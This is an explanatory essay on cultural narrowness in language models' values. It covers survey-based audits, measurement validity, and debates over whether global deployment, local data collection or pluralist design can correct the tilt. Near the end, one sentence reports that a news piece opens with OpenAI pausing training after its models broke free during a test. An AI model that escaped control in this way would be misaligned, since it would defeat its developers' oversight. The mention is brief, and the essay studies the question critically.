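# Does deployment in other societies fix the cultural narrowness of AI values?

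## What cultural narrowness means and how it is measured

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text and generate answers to users' prompts. People in almost every country now use the same few models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023, a series of audits has found that, by default, these models' answers tend to fit the values of rich, English-speaking and Western European societies. Some people hope that worldwide use will correct this bias, because users elsewhere supply conversations, ratings and complaints that the next model can learn from. Judging whether it does requires a clear definition of the bias and a way to measure improvement.

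Cultural narrowness is a model's tendency to express the values and norms of a few societies by default, wherever people use it. Its default behaviour is what it does when nobody has told it which culture or values to follow. For example, suppose a user writes only, "I'm struggling with a loss." A kind reply could mention prayer, the dead person's soul and the comfort of a congregation, or it could suggest rest, a talk with a friend and perhaps a grief counsellor. The model can't tell from the message which reply fits, so it follows its default. If it suggests a counsellor whether the message comes from Stockholm, Lagos or Amman, it is showing cultural narrowness.

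Cultural misgeneralization is an individual error in which a model applies a value or behaviour learned from one society's data in a society where it does not fit. For instance, a model might urge a widow to put her own needs first when she and her family expect to mourn together for months. A narrow default does not cause this error every time, since some people in Amman are secular and some in Stockholm are devout, so a model cannot avoid the error by guessing a user's faith from their country.

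### Facts, practices and values

A model can be wrong about a society's facts, practices or values. The share of an estate that a Jordanian widow inherits is a fact. Practices include how soon a family buries its dead, who visits and what the visitors bring. Values include whether a grieving person should lean on God, on relatives or on a therapist, and whose wishes count when they conflict.

Anyone can look up facts about a society, and people who live there can answer most questions about its practices, though custom varies by region and generation. Questions about values have no answer key to check against. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between test sets. In some, such as CulturalBench, a reply can be plainly incorrect, while in others each scenario offers two defensible courses of action. People within one society also disagree about values,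 and a national average may describe few of them.

Describing a society's values and acting on them are separate abilities, and this affects how to read nearly every study below. If a model misreports what Jordanians think about divorce, a survey can expose that. But a model that reports their views accurately when asked may still give a Jordanian user marriage advice that doesn't take those views into account.

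### How a model gets its defaults

In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and so picks up the habits of the people who wrote it. The later stages, together called post-training, use examples, preferences and rewards to shape how the model answers. For the preference stage, developers collect preference data, which record the response a person chose from several candidates. Given the message about a loss, the model might generate one reply about prayer and one about counselling, and a rater would mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses, and training on its scores makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If most raters come from one kind of society, their preferences shape the model's replies in every country where people use it.

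Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers can use it to make a regional model, which is a model built or fine-tuned for a single country, language or region. Localization is a lighter option that adapts one global model to a country's language, law and norms. Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of designing a model to serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting it to one average set of values.

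The data for any of these can come from two sources. Deployment data are the conversations, ratings, corrections and complaints that people produce by using a released model. Local data are text, survey answers or judgments that someone collects from one society to train or test a model. People who hope that use abroad will correct the tilt are relying on deployment data, but the evidence that the tilt exists comes from local data, especially one survey.

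### The World Values Survey and the map

That survey is the World Values Survey, which researchers repeat every few years in about 120 countries and territories. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 90% of the world's population lives in them. Interviewers question representative samples of adults, mostly face to face at home, about religion, family, gender, trust, security and politics. Most of the studies here use the seventh wave, which began in 2017, as their human reference.

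The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a chart, the Inglehart–Welzel map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life. A society's position depends on ten indicators, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, and two composite indices for post-materialism and autonomy. A greater distance on the map means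 a greater difference in values. No position is inherently better than another, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns against reading the map as a ranking.

To place a model on the map, researchers put the same ten questions to it and allow only a number or a listed option in reply. Tao and colleagues opened each question with the words "You are an average human being", varied that phrase in ten ways and averaged the results. The arithmetic then goes as follows. Each coded answer *x* becomes a standard score, *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the human answers to that question. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the few directions along which a set of answers varies most, supplies weights that combine the ten standard scores into two, PC1 and PC2. A fixed rescaling matches these to the published chart:

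horizontal position = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The weights come only from human answers, so the model's answers don't affect the axes. The misfit between the model and a country is the straight-line distance between their points.

Researchers usually run the test twice. In one run they name no country and treat the answers as the model's default. In the other they use cultural prompting, which means instructing the model to answer as a person from a named country or group would, for example as someone born and living in Jordan.

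### The first audits

The best-known early figure comes from *Which Humans?*, a 2023 study by Atari, Xue and colleagues at Harvard. They put the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, drew 1,000 responses to each, and compared the answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated how similar GPT's answers were to the average human ones. For the 49 nations with the necessary data, they then correlated this similarity with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that GPT's answers tended to be less like those of people in countries culturally further from the US. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and far from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

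The paper described the pattern with an acronym common in psychology, WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Robustness checks suggested that the five traits do not matter equally. A country's similarity to GPT correlated at 0.85 with both its income per head (on a logarithmic scale) and its score on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Both correlations were stronger than the one with cultural distance.

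*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 survey questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. A single regression included all five WEIRD factors (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Wealth was the strongest predictor of fit, and the model's answers were closer to those of people in richer countries (standardized coefficient on distance −0.47). Being Western came next at −0.32 and barely reached statistical significance, while education, industrialization and democracy added nothing reliable. The model represented East Asia and Russia fairly well. It therefore fits people in poor countries worst, and a developer who adds Japanese and Korean raters to make a model look less Western may leave this larger gap unchanged. The study's main weakness is that GPT-3.5 Instruct was already old in 2025.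 The researchers chose it because newer models declined too many questions or gave extreme probabilities.

The later version of Tao and colleagues' audit compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in May 2024, with 107 countries and territories. All five were close to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models' lean towards self-expression hardly changed, but their positions between traditional and secular values varied. GPT-3.5-turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, it was trained with human feedback, and Tao and colleagues suspected that the raters' own values caused the difference. They called this explanation speculative for the later models because OpenAI had not published how it trained them.

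Over four years of releases, the models did not visibly move towards the rest of the world on the self-expression axis. This is weak evidence against the idea that deployment automatically corrects cultural narrowness, because people outside the company cannot tell how much, if anything, the later models learned from users.

Cultural prompting, or naming the country in the prompt, cut GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' values from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81%. Naming Jordan reduced the distance from 4.10 to 0.36. But naming Finland increased GPT-4o's distance from 0.20 to 2.43, and the results for Switzerland and Luxembourg were similar. In these cases, the prompt seems to replace a default that happened to fit the country with a less accurate caricature.

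### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still show this tilt. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a different questionnaire, the one behind the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, and compared the answers with six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. By default, five of the eight came closest to the United States, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models were on average more than 40 points per dimension away from China, so a model's home country evidently does not determine its values. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, but when told to answer as French people, all eight were closer to the Americans than to the French.

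The test covered only six countries, so "closest to the United States" is an imprecise description. GPT-4 matched Iran best in this test and fitted every country except the United States reasonably well, but on Tao and colleagues' map it is next to Australia and New Zealand. The same model therefore resembled quite different countries on two respected questionnaires.

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure on five open-weight models, including Llama 4, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They report that the original findings hold for these models too. They also used a program to search for the best wording of the cultural prompt, and in most settings the wording it found worked better than wording written by hand.

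In the most recent test on the map, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp asked four models to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer, first for "a population of adults" and then for each of 40 named countries. Their map uses a different scale, with the average country 0.40 from the centre, so the figures below can't be compared with Tao and colleagues'. The last column shows how far the model's estimate for a country lags behind that country's latest survey.

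| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 |

Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40. The first column shows that every model did worse than this when asked about an unspecified population, so the models' answers about people in general are far from the human middle. When the question named a country, the error fell by more than half. Current models can describe most societies' values reasonably well, but they do not use this information by default.

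The models' average error in placing countries ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries they placed worst are in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the four models put countries too far towards self-expression even when the prompt named the country. Claude's portrait of a country was typically seven years behind the latest survey wave. That wave ran from 2017 to 2023, so the portrait dates from somewhere between 2010 and 2016, and adding the survey year to the prompt did not make it more current. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. Any correction would need updating as values change, since a model that matched a society perfectly in 2020 would be out of date by now.

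In all these tests, models answer survey questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines advice instead, which is closer to the message about a loss. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a wife's career, a parent who needs care, and a conflict between faith and work. Two other language models scored each piece of advice from 1 (most collectivist) to 5 (most individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score derived from the country's own survey answers. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and the topics with the widest gaps were women's careers and arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the public.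 For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than respondents' views, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text.

The order of these gaps is more reliable than their size. A judge's rating of advice on an arranged marriage and a national average on whether divorce is justifiable measure different things, and putting both on a five-point scale does not give them a common zero point. Germany's gap, for example, was 0.68, close to India's 0.82, even though Western individualism is familiar in German society. Some of the 0.76 probably comes from the method of measurement. The contrasts between Nigeria, Germany and Japan still hold, because any constant error cancels out when countries' gaps are compared.

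### How steady the scores are

The results about the Germans and GPT-4's Iranian neighbours both raise doubts about using values surveys to measure a language model's values. People answer these surveys with some consistency, but a model may change its answer just because a researcher reversed the order of the options.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of its choice. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. In a separate experiment, they asked GPT-4o to weigh lives in different countries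 against each other. When a four-point scale forced a preference, its answers produced a ranking of nationalities. When the scale included a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues also reach a much more negative verdict on cultural prompting than Tao and colleagues do. Models told to answer as a given nationality were further from that nation's people than people from other countries were, about twice as far with the best prompts and six times as far with a standard one. Part of the disagreement may come from the form of the answer. Khan and colleagues compared the single option a model picked with human answers. A single pick will often miss a national average, even when it is the most common answer in the country. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages and got close matches. The two groups also tested models more than a year apart.

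Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, brought the doubt to the Inglehart–Welzel map itself. For each of twelve models and each of the ten questions they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (*σ*seed + *σ*prompt) / *σ*culture

The first term in the ratio's numerator is the spread of answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds. The second is the spread over thirty rewordings that leave the question itself unchanged. The denominator is the spread between the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise exceeds the differences that the test is meant to detect, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral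 to friendly or combative moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units. Safety training also tends to block answers to the questions on which societies differ most. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, gave no answer on homosexuality or abortion, so it has no position on the map.

The denominator behind the 42% measures how far the models differ from one another, so a high ratio means that the test cannot distinguish Claude from Qwen on that question. The test may still distinguish either model from Jordan. Nguyen and Ahmad agree with their predecessors on the broad tilt. All ten models that they could place, from American, European and Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half of the map.

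Researchers can average out the effect of a question's wording, but the effect of the task in which it comes up is harder to deal with, because ordinary use always involves a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (June 2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on matters such as which has the more interesting culture. The models did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task given. Across more than 1.2 million choices of this and a related kind, the surrounding task, which they call the deployment context, changed the results far more than phrasing did. Preferences differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of comparisons. The figure was also 37% for the one model on which they ran controls, compared with 10% when they paraphrased the question and 5% when they changed the randomness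 setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted the most of the five models.

All five models also leaned more towards rich northern countries when the prompt gave no task, and more towards the Global South in the video script. The bare question that auditors regard as neutral is therefore itself a context, and on this measure it produces answers near the northern end of the models' range. These results cover preferences between countries, and nobody has yet asked the ten survey questions in the same contexts. If those answers shift in the same way, standard audits overstate the narrowness that users encounter in some tasks.

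Didenko and colleagues come closest to such a test. They wrote 224 everyday dilemmas along the map's two axes and gave them to twenty models, including GPT-5, in four roles. The models picked the secular or freedom-minded option 80% of the time when judging someone else's conduct, but 57% of the time when acting as the user's agent. A model may therefore express one set of values and act more in line with another. The models' rankings were more stable across roles than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, although mid-ranked models moved by as many as 14 places. No human group has answered these dilemmas, and the secular or freedom-minded option was nearly always listed second, so a habit of picking the second option would raise a model's score.

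A questionnaire score also predicts behaviour poorly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that models often express different values on questionnaires than in open-ended exchanges. Didenko and colleagues cite one benchmark in which the two hardly correlated within the same model (median correlation 0.04).

The findings that hold up are less precise than the published coordinates suggest. The lean towards self-expression appears under many wordings, in models from several countries, and in advice as well as survey answers. Large distances also hold up. Nguyen and Ahmad used the same map scale as Tao and colleagues, so their figures are directly comparable. The largest shift from a change of tone was 2.4 units, which is less than the 4.1 units between GPT-4o and Jordan. But a shift of that size would easily move a model from Finland's position to that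 of a quite different country, so claims about which country a model is closest to deserve little weight. If a model is closer to a country than its predecessor was, that is evidence of correction only if both answered the same questions in the same contexts, under many wordings, and the difference is larger than rewording alone produces.

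## Four answers to the question

People who agree on how far a model's values are from Jordan's can still disagree about how worldwide use will change that distance. Developers who release their models in stages expect use to shrink it. Some researchers reply that use won't be enough, and that someone has to deliberately gather local data, starting with pretraining. Others think use spreads the model's narrow values, because people adapt to the model. Writers on pluralistic alignment and human rights argue that more data can't settle the matter, because the dispute is over which values to aim for and who may choose them. Some of the people below hold two or three of these views.

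### Worldwide use will correct it

The hopeful case rests on iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of steadily more capable models and using what happens with each one to improve the next. OpenAI adopted this policy after at first withholding its early model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the change to a new view of how AI progresses. If powerful AI arrived in a single jump, developers could prepare only by treating today's weaker systems with exaggerated caution. If it arrives through a continuous series of systems, they can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

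OpenAI was writing about misuse, misaligned systems and social disruption, but the reasoning carries over to culture. A developer's staff can test only the situations they think of. They might check replies to the message "I'm struggling with a loss" for tact and attention to suicide risk, but not think to ask how a reply reads to a widow in Amman whose in-laws have moved in for the mourning. Once people in Jordan can use the model, such widows will write to it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), real use contains "a long tail of contexts and edge cases that only show up at scale."

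Some of those contexts are uncommon where the developers live. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious work, sometimes in place of lawyers or teachers who were in short supply, while those in richer countries were usually more cautious. A tester who has only seen lawyers use a chatbot to tidy memos has little reason to check what happens when people use it instead of a lawyer.

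Deployment also produces more feedback than any survey can. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand had rated one reply each week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 ratings a week, over five times the number of people whose survey answers Atari and colleagues used. The ratings would also be current. Waves of the World Values Survey are years apart, whereas a shift in how young Jordanians talk about marriage could show up in conversations within months.

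Ratings may also capture norms that people find hard to put into words. In its statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI accepts that there is "no single moral or social norm" and describes many values as dependent on context and culture, and often tacit. A woman may be unable to state the rules for disagreeing with her mother-in-law, yet immediately recognize that a suggested message breaks them. She can record that reaction with a thumbs-down, without having to explain the rule as she would in a questionnaire.

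Finally, the test by Daryani and colleagues suggests that models already hold much of the needed information but don't use it by default. On this view, feedback only has to teach a model when to use what it already knows about, for example, Jordanian beliefs about mourning. That might take far fewer examples than teaching it the beliefs themselves.

The developer can then train a later model on users' ratings, or its staff can read complaints and rewrite the rules they train it to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, and reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. A developer that wants customers in India also has a financial reason to fix what annoys them.

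OpenAI and Meta have both suggested that data from users could help AI reflect different cultures. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, OpenAI hoped that wider feedback would help ChatGPT "better reflect diverse cultural values around the world." In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, from the same month, Meta gave a similar reason for training on Europeans' public posts and their exchanges with its assistant. It also said that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data.

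Neither company promised that ordinary use would be enough. OpenAI had in mind "broader, democratic feedback", which it was still exploring, and it wrote this while explaining why it had withdrawn an update that gave too much weight to users' short-term reactions. It also conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and gave people more ways to adjust the model. Those settings help a user in Amman who finds them and knows what to ask for, but someone opening the app there for the first time still gets the default. The full claim that use will correct the default therefore goes further than what the companies have said, although they have endorsed most of its parts.

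### Someone has to collect local data on purpose

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), of Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, reject the premise that the model already holds the needed cultural knowledge. In *The Culture Funnel: You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, they argue that most work on cultural alignment takes this for granted and tries to draw the knowledge out of a finished model with better prompts or late adjustments.

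In their funnel, each stage of training gives the model fewer chances to learn how people in a particular society behave. Web text used in pretraining contains a good deal of cultural material, though it over-represents Western, English-speaking people. Post-training then concentrates on mathematics, code, science and reasoning, where culture seldom comes up. The model may also lose some of what it learned before, because training on a narrow set of subjects can overwrite it, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

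The kind of cultural material matters as well as the amount. Sahu and colleagues sort it into knowledge, such as the importance of a festival; preferences, such as a person's view of Brexit; what they call dynamics, such as how to approach strangers in a foreign country; and bias. Most of the material they identify is factual or only mentions things like food and holidays, and they suspect that this helps models with cultural trivia more than with unspoken preferences and social expectations. A model trained on it might be able to list every rite of a Jordanian funeral but still give the widow advice that her family would find cold.

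If they are right, ratings are limited because a rater can choose only among responses the model has already generated. Islamic law sets a waiting period of four months and ten days for most widows. If neither response takes account of it, choosing the better one doesn't add it. A written complaint could get it added if somebody at the company reads the complaint and knows what to do.

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) trace the shortage to an earlier stage, the training data. They studied models built for India and distinguished sharply between speaking a language and sharing its speakers' culture. They hypothesize that Western internet users wrote so much of the pretraining text that a little fine-tuning on Indian languages can't offset it. Developers had also machine-translated much of the fine-tuning material from English, and a conversation translated into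 Hindi may keep its American assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues invoke the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that more data usually beats clever algorithms. They want large bodies of untranslated text that communities write themselves.

The two diagnoses call for somewhat different work. If culture mostly drops out during post-training, a developer can label the cultural material it already has and keep more of it in the later stages. If the developer never had enough of that material, people have to write or digitize more. Chat logs are a poor substitute because the model itself produces much of the text in them.

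Builders of regional models add that the work should be done for the place concerned, and preferably there. Agarwal and colleagues report that the makers of Nanda, a Hindi model, hope to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era" for Hindi speakers, and that the makers of Jais present their Arabic model as a way to preserve Arabic culture. Companies such as Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan are building much larger national models. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues instead that most countries need to adapt the best available model, since few can build their own.

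Agarwal and colleagues care about who holds the data as well as who writes it. In their proposal, local universities, charities and civic groups would keep small, regularly updated collections of prompts, examples and norms. Communities would decide what to record and who may see it, and they could refuse a company's request. Agarwal and colleagues insist that the purpose is "not free labor for AI companies". With deployment data, by contrast, the company sets the conditions of use, and people supply the material while getting something else done.

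The same argument applies to testing. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that Africa needs "institutions capable of producing safety evidence from African contexts". Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, doubts that each of the continent's 54 countries could build one and suggests a shared institute under the African Union. Anthropic's plans for India also belong under this answer more than under iterative deployment. The company is working on tests of locally relevant tasks in fields such as farming and law with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI. Anthropic expects the results to guide improvements for speakers of Indian languages.

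### Use spreads the narrowness

A project manager in Pune writes a message containing "kindly do the needful", a common request in Indian English, and asks a model to make it more professional. The model returns a paragraph that could have come from an office in Chicago. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) uses cases like this to introduce "cultural ghosting", Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang's term for the loss of politeness conventions, idioms and other local markers when a model rewrites Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English.

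The colleague understands the new message and answers it, so neither person has a reason to complain, and the manager may even give the rewrite a thumbs-up. The case for iterative deployment depends on failures becoming visible in use, but this failure looks like a success.

If she keeps using the tool, she may start to write that way unprompted and find her old phrasing clumsy. Her later ratings would favour the style she learned from the model, and her messages, reports and posts would add to the text that future models learn from. A developer could train the next model on this data in good faith and conclude that Indian users prefer Chicago's style. Agarwal and colleagues warn of such homogenization among the populations that are becoming the fastest-growing group of users, and they treat language models as "cultural actors" rather than neutral tools.

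This possibility also complicates the measurements. The distance between a model and a country on the Inglehart–Welzel map shrinks whether the model moves towards the country or the country moves towards the model, so an auditor who recorded only the distance would report a correction in both cases.

The banker in Lagos asked only for a more professional memo, so the model's default determined what counted as professional. One can object that people have always changed how they write to get on with foreigners, and that she may want to sound like a banker in London. That is her right, and a tool that helps her do it serves her values. But it is hard to tell from her accepting the style whether she would have chosen it over others.

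Another group of critics blames the way companies look for harm. Chandran (2026) reported on the problem in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* for *Rest of World*, an outlet that covers technology outside the West. The report opens with OpenAI's decision to pause training after its models broke free during a test. It also includes a far less dramatic example of harm elsewhere, which Werdmuller (2026) quotes in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides," so patients were told that they had received insecticides intravenously.

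Orembo, whom Chandran interviewed, explains why such errors escape attention. Safety institutes mostly study model risks, which come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping to build a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when a system is used in a particular society, and include exclusion, surveillance, language failures and decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every test for model risks and still do harm abroad. Orembo adds that safety rules tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities and a press strong enough to expose failures. Where those are weak, a fault may harm people for years without anyone writing a report that a developer would read.

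Others have made related complaints about the tests themselves. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) use the term "portability gap" for the problem that Western researchers design and validate most safety evaluations, which may leave African routes to severe harm untested. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that people in the Global South must often rely on safety filters made for English, although many users mix two languages in one sentence. Okolo (2025) introduced a series of Brookings Institution commentaries in which writers from the countries concerned question Western definitions of AI safety.

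These critics mostly worry about injury and exclusion, and few of them claim that models convert anyone to American values. Their argument still weakens the hopeful case, because it suggests that models can be widely used for a long time without producing the evidence needed to correct them. Werdmuller adds that evidence may not be enough. People warned Facebook at least fifteen times that hatred against the Rohingya was spreading on it in Myanmar, and the company prioritized other work. Social networks differ from language models, but Facebook also had users everywhere and plenty of feedback.

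### More data cannot settle which values to aim at

Even a developer with a perfect record of what every adult in Jordan values would have to decide how its model should answer a widow who wants to go back to work a month after her husband's death, when his brothers think she should wait. The record would show how many Jordanians would take each side, but not whose view the model should follow.

Sorensen and colleagues, whose work on pluralism Agarwal and colleagues summarize, describe three designs a developer might try. The model could set out the range of views in every reply, let each user steer it towards the values she prefers, or give answers that match the proportions of opinion in the population. The widow would get several options under the first design and support for her own plan under the second. Under the third, the advice she received would depend on what share of the public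 agreed with her. A developer could build all three from the same data.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that intelligence alone "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics, and that being helpful and safe depends on value judgments people disagree about. It gives this as a reason to publish rules that people can debate. Anyone may comment on those rules, though people inside the company give final approval. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, raises the corresponding worry about Anthropic, which trains Claude on a written set of principles called a constitution. Particular people write such a document, so the model may take on their cultural outlook even if every principle is public.

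Writers on human rights object to treating the matter as an engineering problem. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that lists of AI risks come from "human choices about what to name, measure, and address", although companies present them as objective. Once a problem has a technical name, technical fixes tend to displace questions about rights, accountability and remedy. A user who presses thumbs-down gives the company information but gains no right to an explanation or a repair. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, similarly argues for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it.

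Protecting rights can also conflict with matching local opinion. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the models' advice differed most from local views on women's careers and arranged marriage. Matching those views fully would mean encouraging more women to let their families decide. Some people would call that respect for a culture, and others would say that the model had learned to favor the more powerful people in a household. Popken and Raman want developers to build their tests around specific human rights risks. That would give developers a standard other than agreement with the majority, though choosing it is also a value judgment.

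The remaining question is who gets to make these choices. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that countries outside the contest between Washington and Beijing have "little say" over AI's design, testing and rules. He is also an author of *Fluent but Foreign*, so he wants both better data and power more widely shared. Governments made the same complaint in July 2026 at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan objected to a few countries and companies writing the safety standards, and that Costa Rica's science minister said the concentration of AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks. On this view, even a company that collected perfect feedback from Pakistan and acted carefully on all of it would be making a decision that belongs to Pakistanis.

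### What correction through use requires

Six things have to go right for the widow's bad experience in Amman to improve the reply the next widow gets, and each has its doubters.

| Step | What has to be true | Who disputes it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People in other societies are in the data that developers learn from | Advocates of local data, because Western users dominate the text; Orembo, because developers and safety institutes miss many failures abroad |
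| 2 | Their feedback expresses their values | Critics of homogenization, because people may approve of a reply that has erased something they care about |
| 3 | Training carries the lesson over to new situations | Sahu and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, because late adjustments cannot make up for missing knowledge |
| 4 | Earlier models have not already changed the users | Critics of homogenization, because people adapt to the tools they write with |
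| 5 | The developer is aiming at the right values | Writers on pluralism and human rights, because data about opinions do not say which opinions to follow |
| 6 | Somebody with a legitimate claim to decide makes the decision | Vashistha, Orembo and advocates of community control, because a few companies and countries now decide |

The consequences of failure differ from step to step. If Jordanians are missing from the data, or if training doesn't carry their feedback over, the model's default stays roughly where it was, and another audit can detect that. The correction could also succeed only in part, improving the model for Indians but not for Ethiopians. If users change before the model does, the gap closes and the audit looks encouraging. A mistake about the aim or about who may decide can remain even when the model changes exactly as its developer intended.

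Deliberately gathering local data is meant to deal with the first three steps, and it could help with the fourth if people wrote the material before they got used to the model. It doesn't avoid the last two, because somebody still has to choose whose essays go into the Hindi collection and what the model should do when the writers disagree.

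## Whose conversations reach training

A widow in Amman can influence the next model only if her conversation gets into its training data. She needs access to a chatbot and a reason to use it. Her privacy settings and local law must allow the company to train on the conversation, and the company's filters must keep it. Even then, it is one conversation among millions, mixed with text from many other sources. AI companies publish a good deal about who uses their products but very little about whose conversations they train on, so outsiders have to reconstruct the later steps from public datasets.

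### Who can use a chatbot, and who does

OpenAI does not operate in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, where about a fifth of the world's people live. Some of them reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the company estimates location from internet addresses, which can give the wrong result for VPN connections, so the statistics may count a student in Tehran as a user in the Netherlands.

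A model can still know a lot about a country that its developer doesn't serve. The models in Daryani and colleagues' test placed Iran most accurately, presumably because they had learned about Iranians from other text. But without users in Iran, a developer has no record of how Iranians react to its model's answers.

In countries where ChatGPT is available, many people still can't use it. Popken and Raman's interviewees in the Global South described uneven access to devices, training and internet connections. In parts of Mexico, a school may have only one computer.

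Even so, chatbot users are a more varied group than they were. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023. But that growth is relative to where each region started, so the fastest-growing region can still supply few of the conversations.

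It is hard to work out each country's share of ChatGPT conversations. The world map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, ranks countries by messages per person, so a small rich country can rank above India while sending a tiny fraction of India's messages. SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India* reports that India had passed 100 million weekly users by February 2026, which made it the largest market outside the United States. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and over a billion users a year later, so Indians were probably somewhere between a tenth and a seventh of users.

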